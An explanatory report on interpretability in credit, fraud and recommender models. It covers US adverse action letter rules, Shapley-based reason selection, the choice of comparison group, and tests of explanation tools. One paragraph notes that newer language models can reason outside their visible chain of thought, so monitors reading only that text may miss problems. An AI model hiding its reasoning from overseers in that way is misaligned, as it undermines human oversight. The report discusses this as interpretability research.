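# What interpretability is for in recommender, credit and fraud detection systems

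## What these models decide, and who needs them explained

Credit scoring models, fraud detection models and recommender systems turn data about a case into a score, a number that a company or public authority then acts on. The case may be a borrower, a card payment or a post in a social media feed. The inputs a model uses, such as credit utilization (the share of a credit limit in use) or the time since the last transaction, are its features. In lending and fraud control, the institution usually sets a threshold at which the score triggers a decision. A recommender system selects and orders items for a user. Its ranker, the model that scores the items, does not need a threshold because the order itself is the decision.

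Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to make such models understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". The definition doesn't specify which human or what they want to do with the explanation, and a refused borrower needs a different explanation from the engineer who built the model.

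### Credit scores

A credit score predicts how a person will handle debt. According to *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, scoring formulas typically use a person's bill-paying history, current debts, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, recent applications for credit, and any debt collection, foreclosure or bankruptcy. Lenders use the score to accept or refuse applicants and to set interest rates and credit limits. Landlords and insurers use it too. Most scores run from 300 to 850, and a person has more than one because the score depends on the formula, the source of the data and the day it is calculated.

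FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how the company builds the best-known US credit score. Analysts take two snapshots of the same people's credit files, 24 months apart, and build a formula that links features in the earlier snapshot to whether the later one shows that people paid. VantageScore 4.0, a competing model, uses the same approach. According to VantageScore's *Mortgage FAQs*, its developers used 45 million anonymized files, checked for default within 24 months, and derived some features with machine learning. Equifax's *Approve More Borrowers with a New Standard for Mortgage Credit Scores* specifies that default here means falling 90 or more days behind. Lenders that sell mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored buyers of US home loans, may now use either VantageScore 4.0 or the older Classic FICO, according to *Credit Scores*,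 a page from FHFA, the agency that oversees both buyers, so the same applicant can have two accepted scores, each with its own reasons.

The outcome takes two years to arrive, and a lender that refuses an applicant may never learn whether she would have repaid. These missing outcomes distort the data. FICO looked at people with collections or adverse public records but no earlier credit account, and found that only 18.8% of them had a usable repayment record two years later. FICO thought this group was a poor guide to the other 81.2%, because its members had probably passed unusually strict checks to get credit at all. FICO had a commercial interest in saying so, since sellers of VantageScore advertise its wider reach, but the statistical concern is fair.

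### Payment fraud scores

Fraud checks on a payment start while the customer waits. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a card system modelled on their industrial partner's. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit. Hand-written rules then refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent. The system compares each remaining payment with the cardholder's habits, using further features such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last one. More hand-written rules and a trained model score each payment, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest few.

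In that design the model only raised alerts, after the payment had gone through. Other systems use the score to approve or block payments automatically. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that approves a payment scoring at or below a lower threshold, blocks one at or above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to an analyst. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for one large online retailer, whose scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approved payments below 500, which made up 82.1% of the total, and refused those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the payments in between. An analyst there sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the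 card or account, then allows the payment, rejects it or passes it to a senior colleague.

Some payment companies have begun to replace hand-built features with models that read the raw transaction history. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Ant International, a neural network that reads up to 300 of the user's earlier transactions within a 120-millisecond limit. The company intervenes in the riskiest 0.5% of traffic.

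It can take months to find out whether a payment was fraudulent. Investigators settle a few cases quickly by phone. Cardholders report other frauds by disputing a charge, and in the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a payment counts as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month. Of the fraud reports that Ant International had received by late October for payments made in April and May 2026, about 66% had arrived within 30 days and 94% within 90. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), confirming a possible problem with a risk model can take six months or longer after it is detected.

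Once a payment is blocked, nobody can observe whether it would have been fraud. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) uses invented figures to illustrate how fraud labels are lost. Of 10,000 frauds, the card network declines 4,000, another 2,000 go unreported, 1,500 are reported too late for training and about 200 are labelled wrongly, which leaves about 2,300 to learn from.

### Feed rankers

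A typical feed ranker starts with a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. For each post, the model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end or hide it. It bases these estimates on the user's past clicks, follows and viewing time, and on the post's content, author and age. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight it has chosen, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

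In a recommender system, the outcome arrives within seconds or minutes, when the user clicks or scrolls on. The platform can retrain on millions of these outcomes a day. But click logs don't record whether the user was glad to have read the post or came away misinformed. A ranker is also hard to explain in a way that a loan model is not, because a post's position depends on the other candidates in the pool. A full explanation of why a user saw a post therefore has to mention the posts ranked below it.

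### One refused loan

An institution could judge these models largely by their errors if outcomes came quickly and completely. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises when people care about something, such as fairness, that they could not fully write into the model's objective or its tests. They call this incompleteness. They exempt systems whose mistakes do little harm and systems with a long record of validation, and they include ad servers in the exemption. The exemption looks doubtful for an ad server that shows ads for well-paid jobs mostly to men.

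Suppose a lender requires a score of 660 for a car loan and refuses a woman who scores 641. She has used 88% of the limit on her cards, she opened three new accounts last year, and her file includes a debt in collection that belongs to a stranger with a similar name.

She needs to know that a collection counted against her, in enough detail to recognize that the debt is not hers. If the file had been correct, she would want to know what to change to reach 660. A list of the features that matter most in the model overall would not help her do either.

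The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score in each case. Seeing which inputs lowered the score helps the officer compare them with facts outside the file, such as a card balance the applicant paid off last week. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that front-line staff may also use an explanation to choose between actions. In a fraud team, that could mean deciding what to ask the customer.

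A single refusal is weak evidence for developers, who look for patterns across thousands of files, such as a feature that carries information from after the application date. Amarasinghe and colleagues retell a medical example of the kind of error at stake, in which models of pneumonia risk gave asthma patients unreasonably low scores because the data did not record that hospitals routinely treat such patients more intensively. The managers who decide on deployment want a shorter account of how the model decides in general and where its data are sparse.

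Regulators and outside auditors ask about the lender's conduct, including whether the reasons in the refusal letter match what the model computed and whether any feature stands in for sex or ethnicity. An auditor cannot answer the second question from one applicant's file, and needs many decisions to compare and often access to the model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call interpretability local when it concerns the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan application, and global when it concerns the patterns in a model as a whole. They also expect users to need different explanations depending on their time and expertise. An auditor can spend weeks on a model, while a fraud analyst has perhaps a minute to review a payment.

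These purposes can also conflict. Details that help an honest applicant improve her position may help someone else game the model. Gaming, also called strategic behaviour, means changing the inputs to get a better decision without changing what the model is meant to predict. Fraud teams take this risk seriously enough that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had to invent the sample rules in their article because the real ones were confidential.

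### How people produce explanations

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Feature attribution, the most common kind in practice, gives each feature a share of the score. If a typical approved borrower scores 700, the applicant's 59-point shortfall might split into 31 points for utilization, 18 for the new accounts and 14 for the collection, minus 4 for her long credit history. The borrower used for comparison is called the reference record, and changing it changes the shares. The Shapley value, a popular version of feature attribution, averages a feature's effect over all orders in which features can be added. At the retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, analysts saw the six features with the largest shares, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and green if they pushed it away.

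A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, an applicant's score would have reached 660 if her credit utilization had been 45%. Such an explanation gives her recourse, the ability to obtain a better decision, only if the change is within her control. An explanation that she would have been approved if her oldest account were ten years older doesn't help her, even if it is true, because she can't change the account's age.

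An inherently interpretable model, such as a table of points or a short decision tree, is simple enough that people can read how it computes its score. No separate method has to reconstruct the reasons, so there is little doubt about faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe such models as comparable in performance to complex ones, but some companies in payments are adopting more complex models. Han and colleagues report that overall loss rates at Ant International were 37.9% lower with a new network than with the previous decision-tree system. Many of the network's inputs are scrambled codes for cards, devices and connections. An attribution method can assign such a code a share of the score, but an analyst would struggle to interpret the result.

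Other methods examine a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is false. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active components, ideally ones a person can name. Most of this work concerns language models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a practical reason for it at the AI company Anthropic: newer models can do more of their reasoning outside the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, so people who read only that text may miss problems.

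### How to tell whether an explanation works

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers don't test the explanation on people but score it by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features it mentions. This makes sense once experiments with people have shown that the proxy reflects quality. Human-grounded evaluation gives real people, often lay people, a simplified task, such as picking the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, or saying what change to the input would change the output. Only application-grounded evaluation measures what an institution wants, which is for the real users to do their real task better, for example for doctors to diagnose better or loan officers to catch more errors. It is also the slowest and most expensive level.

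Simpler evaluations could replace tests with real users on real tasks if they predicted the results of those tests, but often they seem not to. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's success at predicting a model's output did not indicate whether the explanations helped them with an actual decision. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports a study on matching papers to peer reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed that the highlights helped, yet they made worse decisions. Marking passages that the paper and the reviewer's profile had in common worked better than either the explanations or the model score alone, although it explained nothing about the model. The study used stand-in participants on a substitute task, so it is itself only human-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme.

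In a study of explanations, the comparison group matters as much as the participants. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize a study that gave anaesthetists risk predictions with explanations during surgery, because no group saw the predictions alone. Any improvement in the doctors' performance may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

Goal-directed interpretability is work that researchers choose and judge by a stated practical goal, not by understanding in general. The closest statement of the idea comes from language model research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now tie projects to a proxy task, an objective test on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal. They changed their approach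 because of their experience with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. They tracked how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but could not say how much an improvement in those measures mattered. They learned more from practical tests, where probes built on sparse autoencoders mostly failed to hold up better on unfamiliar data, as the team had expected them to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool, which is consistent with these results if their value depends on the task. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has since turned towards work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

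One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that researchers can almost never foresee the use of the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to. This objection is serious for a young science of neural networks but weaker for lending and fraud control, where a law or someone's job usually sets the goal before anyone picks a method.

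## Credit denial letters in the United States: turning a score into reasons

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, to entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The same rule applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Lawyers call these decisions adverse actions, and the letter that reports one an adverse action notice. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice, which may either list the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

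*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve periodical Consumer Compliance Outlook, opens with the Senate report that explained the requirement to give reasons. The senators expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. They also expected rejected applicants to learn where they fell short, such as having moved to the area too recently or already owing too much. The CFPB's Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), cites a further purpose from the same report, which is to let applicants correct mistakes in the lender's information.

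The letter's one short list of reasons has to serve all three purposes, and each requires something different. Deterrence works only if the reasons are true, because a lender that refused someone over her national origin could otherwise give a false but harmless-looking reason. The letter can expose an error, such as the stranger's debt in the car loan applicant's file, only if it mentions that entry. To teach applicants, it should name the shortcomings that matter most.

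### What the letter must contain

Regulation B, which implements the statute, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a denial. A lender cannot merely write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The rule's official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see why it is relevant, such as the age of her car. Lenders don't have to give a set number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

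The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that led to the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down after reading her file, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the model scored the same factors. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them. Sending that list does not fulfill the lender's duty to explain the refusal.

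The official interpretation doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that the CFPB once cited this leeway in a blog post as a feature of the rule that suits AI models. The leeway makes letters easier to produce, but an applicant can receive an accurate letter and still have to guess what was wrong.

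### The law after the 2025 withdrawals

The CFPB was stricter in Circular 2022-03. A lender may not use a complex model if it cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. It also cited an appendix of Regulation B on the sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. If the true reason is not on the form, the lender may not tick the nearest one instead. The CFPB discussed those forms again in Circular 2023-03, *Adverse Action Notification Requirements and Proper Use of Sample Forms* (2023). A law firm's commentary, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), said it showed "overt suspicion towards AI and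 machine learning".

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), which advises consumers' lawyers, counts 67 documents in the same withdrawal and found no criticism of any particular one. The CFPB gave general reasons, saying that it wants to issue guidance only where that reduces the burden on companies and that it is cutting back its own enforcement.

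Withdrawing the CFPB circulars has little legal effect because, by their own standard wording, they imposed no legal requirements on outside parties. The statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation remain, so a lender that scores applicants with a neural network must still give them accurate reasons, just as one that uses a table of points must. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a later rule removed the effects test from Regulation B in July 2026. That test covered neutral-looking practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group. The rule left the notice duty in place, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The practical effect of the withdrawal may be larger, because the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize action against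 companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Consumers' lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning in court, as NCLC advises.

### Two example methods

The official interpretation describes two methods lenders can use to select reasons, both of which suit a table of points. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. Or it can use the average for all applicants instead. The CFPB accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

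These two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant earns 15 points for utilization and 30 for the length of her credit history. Applicants just above the passing mark average 35 points on each. Compared with them, she is 20 points short on utilization and 5 short on history, so the letter lists utilization first. All applicants together, including many with long and spotless files, average 38 points for utilization and 56 for history. Compared with that average, she is 23 points short on utilization and 26 short on history, so the letter lists history first.

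A table of points at least makes the subtraction easy, because each factor adds the same points regardless of the other factors. More flexible models contain interactions, so high utilization might lower the score slightly in a long, clean file but much more in one with three new accounts. Utilization then has no fixed number of points to compare, and the lender needs a rule for dividing the joint effect among the factors.

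### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a rule of this kind in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They start from a model that predicts an applicant's probability of default, *p*, and a lender that refuses applicants whose *p* is above a threshold. They work with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because such models usually have a simpler form on that scale. Higher log-odds mean a riskier applicant. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

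The lender begins by grouping related features into factors that an applicant would recognize, so that several measures of credit history become one. Grouping also avoids impossible records. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, keep card balance, card limit and utilization together because changing one alone would describe a borrower who could not exist. (Agus Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.)

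The lender then picks a reference record that the model would approve. It replaces the reference record's factors with the applicant's, one after another, and notes how much each replacement raises the log-odds. The rise can depend on which factors the lender has already replaced, so it averages over every possible order. The average for a factor *k* is its baseline Shapley value:

$$E_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\Big[f\big(x^D_{S\cup\{k\}},\,x^A_{\text{rest}}\big)-f\big(x^D_{S},\,x^A_{\text{rest}}\big)\Big]$$

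*f* is the model's log-odds, *K* is the set of all factors, and *S* is a set of factors already switched to the declined applicant's values, *x^D*, while the rest keep the values of the approved reference record, *x^A*. The square bracket is the rise in log-odds when factor *k* is also switched to the applicant's value. The fraction in front is the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*. The results for all factors add up to the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference record.

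The car loan applicant can serve as an example, with invented figures. Her file has three adverse factors: high utilization, new accounts and a collection. The model puts her log-odds at −1.0, a default probability of about 27%, and those of the reference record at −3.0, about 5%. The lender refuses anyone above −2.0, about 12%. The model gives these outputs for the mixed records in between:

| Factors set to the applicant's values | Log-odds of default |
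|---|---|
| None (the reference record) | −3.0 |
| Utilization | −2.2 |
| New accounts | −2.8 |
| Collection | −2.6 |
| Utilization and new accounts | −1.4 |
| Utilization and collection | −1.8 |
| New accounts and collection | −2.4 |
| All three (her application) | −1.0 |

The three factors can switch in six orders. Utilization adds 1.4 in the three orders where it switches after the new accounts and 0.8 in the other three, because the combined effect of high utilization and new accounts is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The average for utilization is 1.1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the new accounts and 0.4 for the collection, and the three values add up to the gap of 2.0.

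The lender names the largest factors as the principal reasons. If it names only two, the letter mentions the applicant's utilization and new accounts but not the collection, the one entry in her file that is wrong. Deleting the collection would not have won her the loan, since her log-odds would still be −1.4, but the same debt may count against her at the next lender. Listing the collection as a third reason, which the official interpretation allows, would have prompted her to check her file.

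The number of model outputs needed doubles with each added factor. Six factors need 64 outputs for each reference record, and twenty need more than a million, which is another argument for grouping. Nair and colleagues show that if the model contains no interactions beyond pairs, four outputs per pair are enough, or 760 for twenty features.

The CFPB's warning about approximations applies less to the Wells Fargo procedure than to some others, because every number in the table comes from the lender's own model. Several popular methods instead fit a simple linear model around the applicant's record and explain that model. Nair and colleagues reject these methods for denial letters because an approved record may lie far away, where the linear model no longer fits. The remaining worry is that the lender's model may be less reliable on mixed records. In a simulation where the true risks were known,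 Sudjianto and Burakov found a typical error of about 0.25 log-odds on such records. That is small compared with the average gap of 1.48 between refused applicants and approved reference records, but it could reverse the order of two factors whose shares are close.

### Factors that do harm only together

Averaging over orders splits a joint effect equally between two factors. Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this produces an unhelpful letter. A short credit history and high utilization together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither raises them alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The baseline Shapley values are 2 for credit history, 2 for utilization, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting the utilization alone would lower the log-odds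 by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the utilization figure were a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by how far the log-odds would fall if each one alone improved also fails, as Shanklin and colleagues show. Suppose the model adds the penalty of 4 when *either* the history is short or the utilization is high, and the applicant has both problems. Improving one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets a zero and neither appears in the letter, although together they add 4 to her log-odds. The Shapley values are 2 and 2 in this case as well, so a lender can't tell from them whether fixing one problem would remove the whole penalty or none of it.

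How often this matters depends on how many strong interactions a lender's model contains and how many reasons the lender lists. A letter with four reasons would include every factor in the first example, but if there were eight or ten adverse factors, it would have to leave some out. The law doesn't settle which ones to list, because the official interpretation forbids omitting a principal reason but doesn't define "principal" for a model with interactions. The principal reason could be the factor with the largest share of the gap or the one whose correction would make the most difference. Dividing the gap avoids counting the same harm twice, but the second meaning would be more useful to an applicant looking for errors, at least where a single correction would help.

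### Choosing whom to compare her with

Every number in the procedure also depends on the reference record, which Nair and colleagues let the lender choose. They say lenders commonly use values at or near the best possible for every factor, but suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. A lender could also use the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant, which would turn the letter into a counterfactual explanation, or the nearest point the applicant could reach by changing only some factors. According to Nair and colleagues, the drawbacks of using a nearest point are that the boundary is itself estimated from data and that the lender would have to explain a different comparison to each customer.

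Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference record close to the approval threshold. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and comparing her with a near-perfect borrower doesn't show what approval requires. If the reference record has a 30-year credit history, the letter may list a short history as the first reason even though the lender regularly approves people whose history is just as short. The first of the regulator's two example methods is consistent with this argument, since it uses applicants at or slightly above the passing mark. Nair and colleagues used the 75th percentile of each feature in their illustration, which Shanklin and colleagues think is harder to justify.

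Even when a lender compares refused applicants only with people who narrowly passed, the reasons it gives can depend on which of those people it chooses. Sudjianto and Burakov showed this by simulating credit files with six groups of features, training a model on them and refusing the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed. They picked the 50 either at random from all narrow passes or by taking those whose files the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risks, while keeping the same comparison applicants, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

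Sudjianto and Burakov describe an applicant who had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. The randomly drawn group also used 53% of their limits on average, and only about half had ever been 30 days late. Compared with that group, late payment accounted for 1.87 of the applicant's log-odds and card use for almost nothing. The 50 similar applicants had all paid late before, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, late payment fell to 0.61 and card use rose to 1.14, becoming the leading reason. The applicant's file and the model were the same in both comparisons. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large, and the files are simulated, so the size of the effect in a real portfolio could differ.

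Neither letter would be false. The random group fits the official wording better, since the CFPB's example refers to the average of applicants near the passing mark without restricting it to similar ones. Whether a method that changes the leading reason for a third of applicants gives "substantially similar" results is at least debatable. The similar group may be more useful to the applicant. She cannot undo a late payment, and the comparison shows that people with late payments do get approved when they use less of their credit. (Whether people can act on such information, and whether they game it, is a separate question.)

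Freedom to choose the comparison group weakens deterrence, because a lender that chose after seeing the results could keep an awkward reason out of the letter. Shanklin and colleagues cite a similar concern from earlier work, that ambiguity in post-hoc explanations lets companies select ones that are hard to contest. Fixing the comparison group in advance and keeping a record of it would remove much of that opportunity.

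A lender that names a factor without its direction can mislead applicants, as the same simulated applicant illustrates. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the file was the second-largest reason for refusal, at 0.40, in the comparison with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that, at high utilization, a young file carried less risk than an old one. A lender with such a model could write "length of credit history" and comply with the official interpretation, but almost any reader would think the history was too short.

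### When the lender retrains the model

Lenders rebuild their models from time to time, and training usually involves some randomness. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested how much this randomness alone changes the explanations. They trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well, and each had a 77.4% to 78.1% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked 79 features by the sum of their absolute Shapley values across all accounts.

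The top of the ranking barely changed across the 100 models. The credit limit came first in 96 and second in the other four, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month came second in 93. The bottom was also steady, but in the middle one feature took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The amount of the latest payment ranked third or fourth in 78 models and fell out of the top four in the other 22, which matters if a lender lists four reasons. Lin and Wang advise lenders to examine features with unstable ranks before relying on them in letters to customers.

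Their results support that advice only indirectly. They ranked features across the whole portfolio, and the order of reasons for one person could be more or less stable. They also split each month's repayment status into many separate features, including the one with 25 ranks. A lender that grouped all of these into "payment history" would probably see less movement. It is also unclear whether a change after retraining makes a letter wrong, since two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons and each letter can be accurate. But an applicant who pays down her cards because of one letter, applies again and receives different reasons has learned less than the senators of 1976 intended.

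### Tests of accuracy that disagree

A lender that wants to show its letters are accurate needs a test of faithfulness, and researchers have proposed many. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known tests can contradict each other. Infidelity measures how badly the shares in an explanation predict the change in the score when someone alters the inputs. Sufficiency measures how much of the score disappears when the model receives only the features the explanation names, and comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when it receives all the other features instead. A good explanation has low infidelity, a small loss under sufficiency and a large loss under comprehensiveness.

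The proof uses a model with four features and a case that scores 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that assigns the features exactly those values has an infidelity of zero, and it names features 1 and 2 as the most important. But the score falls by 19 when the model receives only features 1 and 2, and by 13 when it receives only features 2 and 3, so an explanation that names 2 and 3 does better on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19, against 14 for features 1 and 2, so an explanation that names 3 and 4 does better on comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score, much as a missed payment never raises the score in a sensible credit model.

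Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful is not enough. An explanation that names credit utilization could mean that the refusal depended on utilization or that utilization was enough to cause it, and each claim needs its own test. For denial letters, they think the choice between them should be based on the letter's form, the rules on its content and the purposes Congress gave it. Not everyone will accept that these considerations lead to one answer, and Shanklin and colleagues themselves find that they conflict on how to treat joint effects.

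Their analysis also shows why auditors of these letters should be careful in choosing a test. Among all letters of a given length, the one the Wells Fargo procedure selects always gets the highest mark on one test, a variant of an established measure that correlates changes in the score with the factors named. A bank that used both the procedure and this test would find every one of its letters the best possible for its length, including the letter that leaves out the utilization error. FinRegLab, a US research organization, has used different criteria to test commercial tools that produce reasons. Shanklin and colleagues want anyone who evaluates an explanation to report which test they used and why. The official interpretation of Regulation B doesn't require them to report either.

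## How banks and outside reviewers check a credit model

Most checks on a credit model take place before the bank uses it to decide on applications. Developers test the model while they build it, a separate team in the bank looks for faults, and both keep monitoring it after launch. Several of these checks rely on the same post-hoc explanations that lenders use for refusal letters, so a bank needs to know which explanation tools it can trust. FinRegLab, a research organization, worked with economists at Stanford to test a range of these tools.

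### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues used the credit files of Americans who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained two simple models on 44 features: a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of default) and a small neural network. They also trained two complex models on all 652 available features: a larger neural network and an XGBoost model (which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). Technology companies contributed six more models.

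Five companies and the research team then applied nine explanation tools to 3,000 refused applicants, naming four features behind each refusal. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the team checked the answers indirectly. It looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If the model would have approved that neighbour, something other than those four features must have mattered. The team also improved the four features and counted how many refusals turned into approvals. These are the averages for the complex models:

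| How the tool chose the four features | Neighbours the model would approve | Refusals that became approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values that raised the risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME, the best known of the methods that fit a simple linear model around the applicant's record, did little better than chance on complex models. Some tools estimated Shapley values but ranked features by the size of those values alone, ignoring whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk, so a feature that strongly helped an applicant could appear among the reasons for refusing her. These tools also did worse than those in the top row. The differences between tools were much smaller on the simple models.

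The better tools mostly agreed with one another. Many of their remaining disagreements on complex models disappeared when the team grouped related features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. The two tests also ranked the types of tool the same way, which is reassuring given the proof that tests of faithfulness can contradict each other.

Even with the best tools, most refused applicants were still refused after the four features improved. Many were far above the risk threshold, and each feature has little weight in a model with hundreds of them. The companies tried to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, but for complex models they often needed either many changes or implausibly large ones. A tool can therefore describe a refusal well without giving the applicant a realistic way to reverse it. The data provider required the team to hide some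 feature names, so the tests did not cover the wording an applicant would read.

### Building the model

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how lenders use such tools. It draws on discussions with banks including Citibank, JPMorgan Chase, Fifth Third and Synchrony, so it is a good guide to what large banks say they do, but it doesn't test whether those practices work.

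One early task is to find leaked features, which carry information the lender would not have when it makes the decision, such as an account balance recorded after the borrower stopped paying. A model that uses one performs very well in testing but fails in use. FinRegLab recommends examining the input data for leaks. Developers can use feature attributions to decide where to start, because an obscure feature that accounts for a huge share of the score is worth checking.

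Developers also use partial dependence plots to look for implausible relationships. These plots show how the model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. To draw one, developers set the feature to the same value for every applicant in a sample, average the model's outputs, and repeat for other values. If predicted risk falls as missed payments rise, either the data contain an error or the model has learned a quirk. Averages can hide opposite effects in different groups, so developers may also draw a separate line for each applicant.

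They can then retrain the model with a monotonic constraint, which allows the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature rises and everything else stays the same. Such a constraint on the age of a credit file would have prevented the misleading letter to the simulated applicant whose 24-year-old account counted against her. But some relationships change direction. FinRegLab notes that the safest borrowers often use a moderate amount of their credit, while people who use almost none or nearly all of it are riskier. A monotonic constraint on credit use can therefore make the model less accurate.

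Developers can measure a model's accuracy without explaining how it works. They set aside some of the data, preferably from a later period, and check how well the model predicts outcomes it has not seen. A large drop in accuracy from the training data to this data is a sign of overfitting, meaning the model has learned chance patterns in its training sample.

### Models that people can read directly

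Some lenders avoid much of the need for post-hoc tools by restricting the form of the model. In an additive model, each feature makes its own separate contribution to the log-odds of default:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Here *p* is the probability of default, *β*₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that anyone can plot and inspect. A table of points is an additive model whose curves are step functions. In any additive model, once the lender has chosen a reference record, a feature's contribution to a refusal is the difference between the curve's value for the applicant and its value for the reference record. Developers can also add and plot terms for a few pairs of features.

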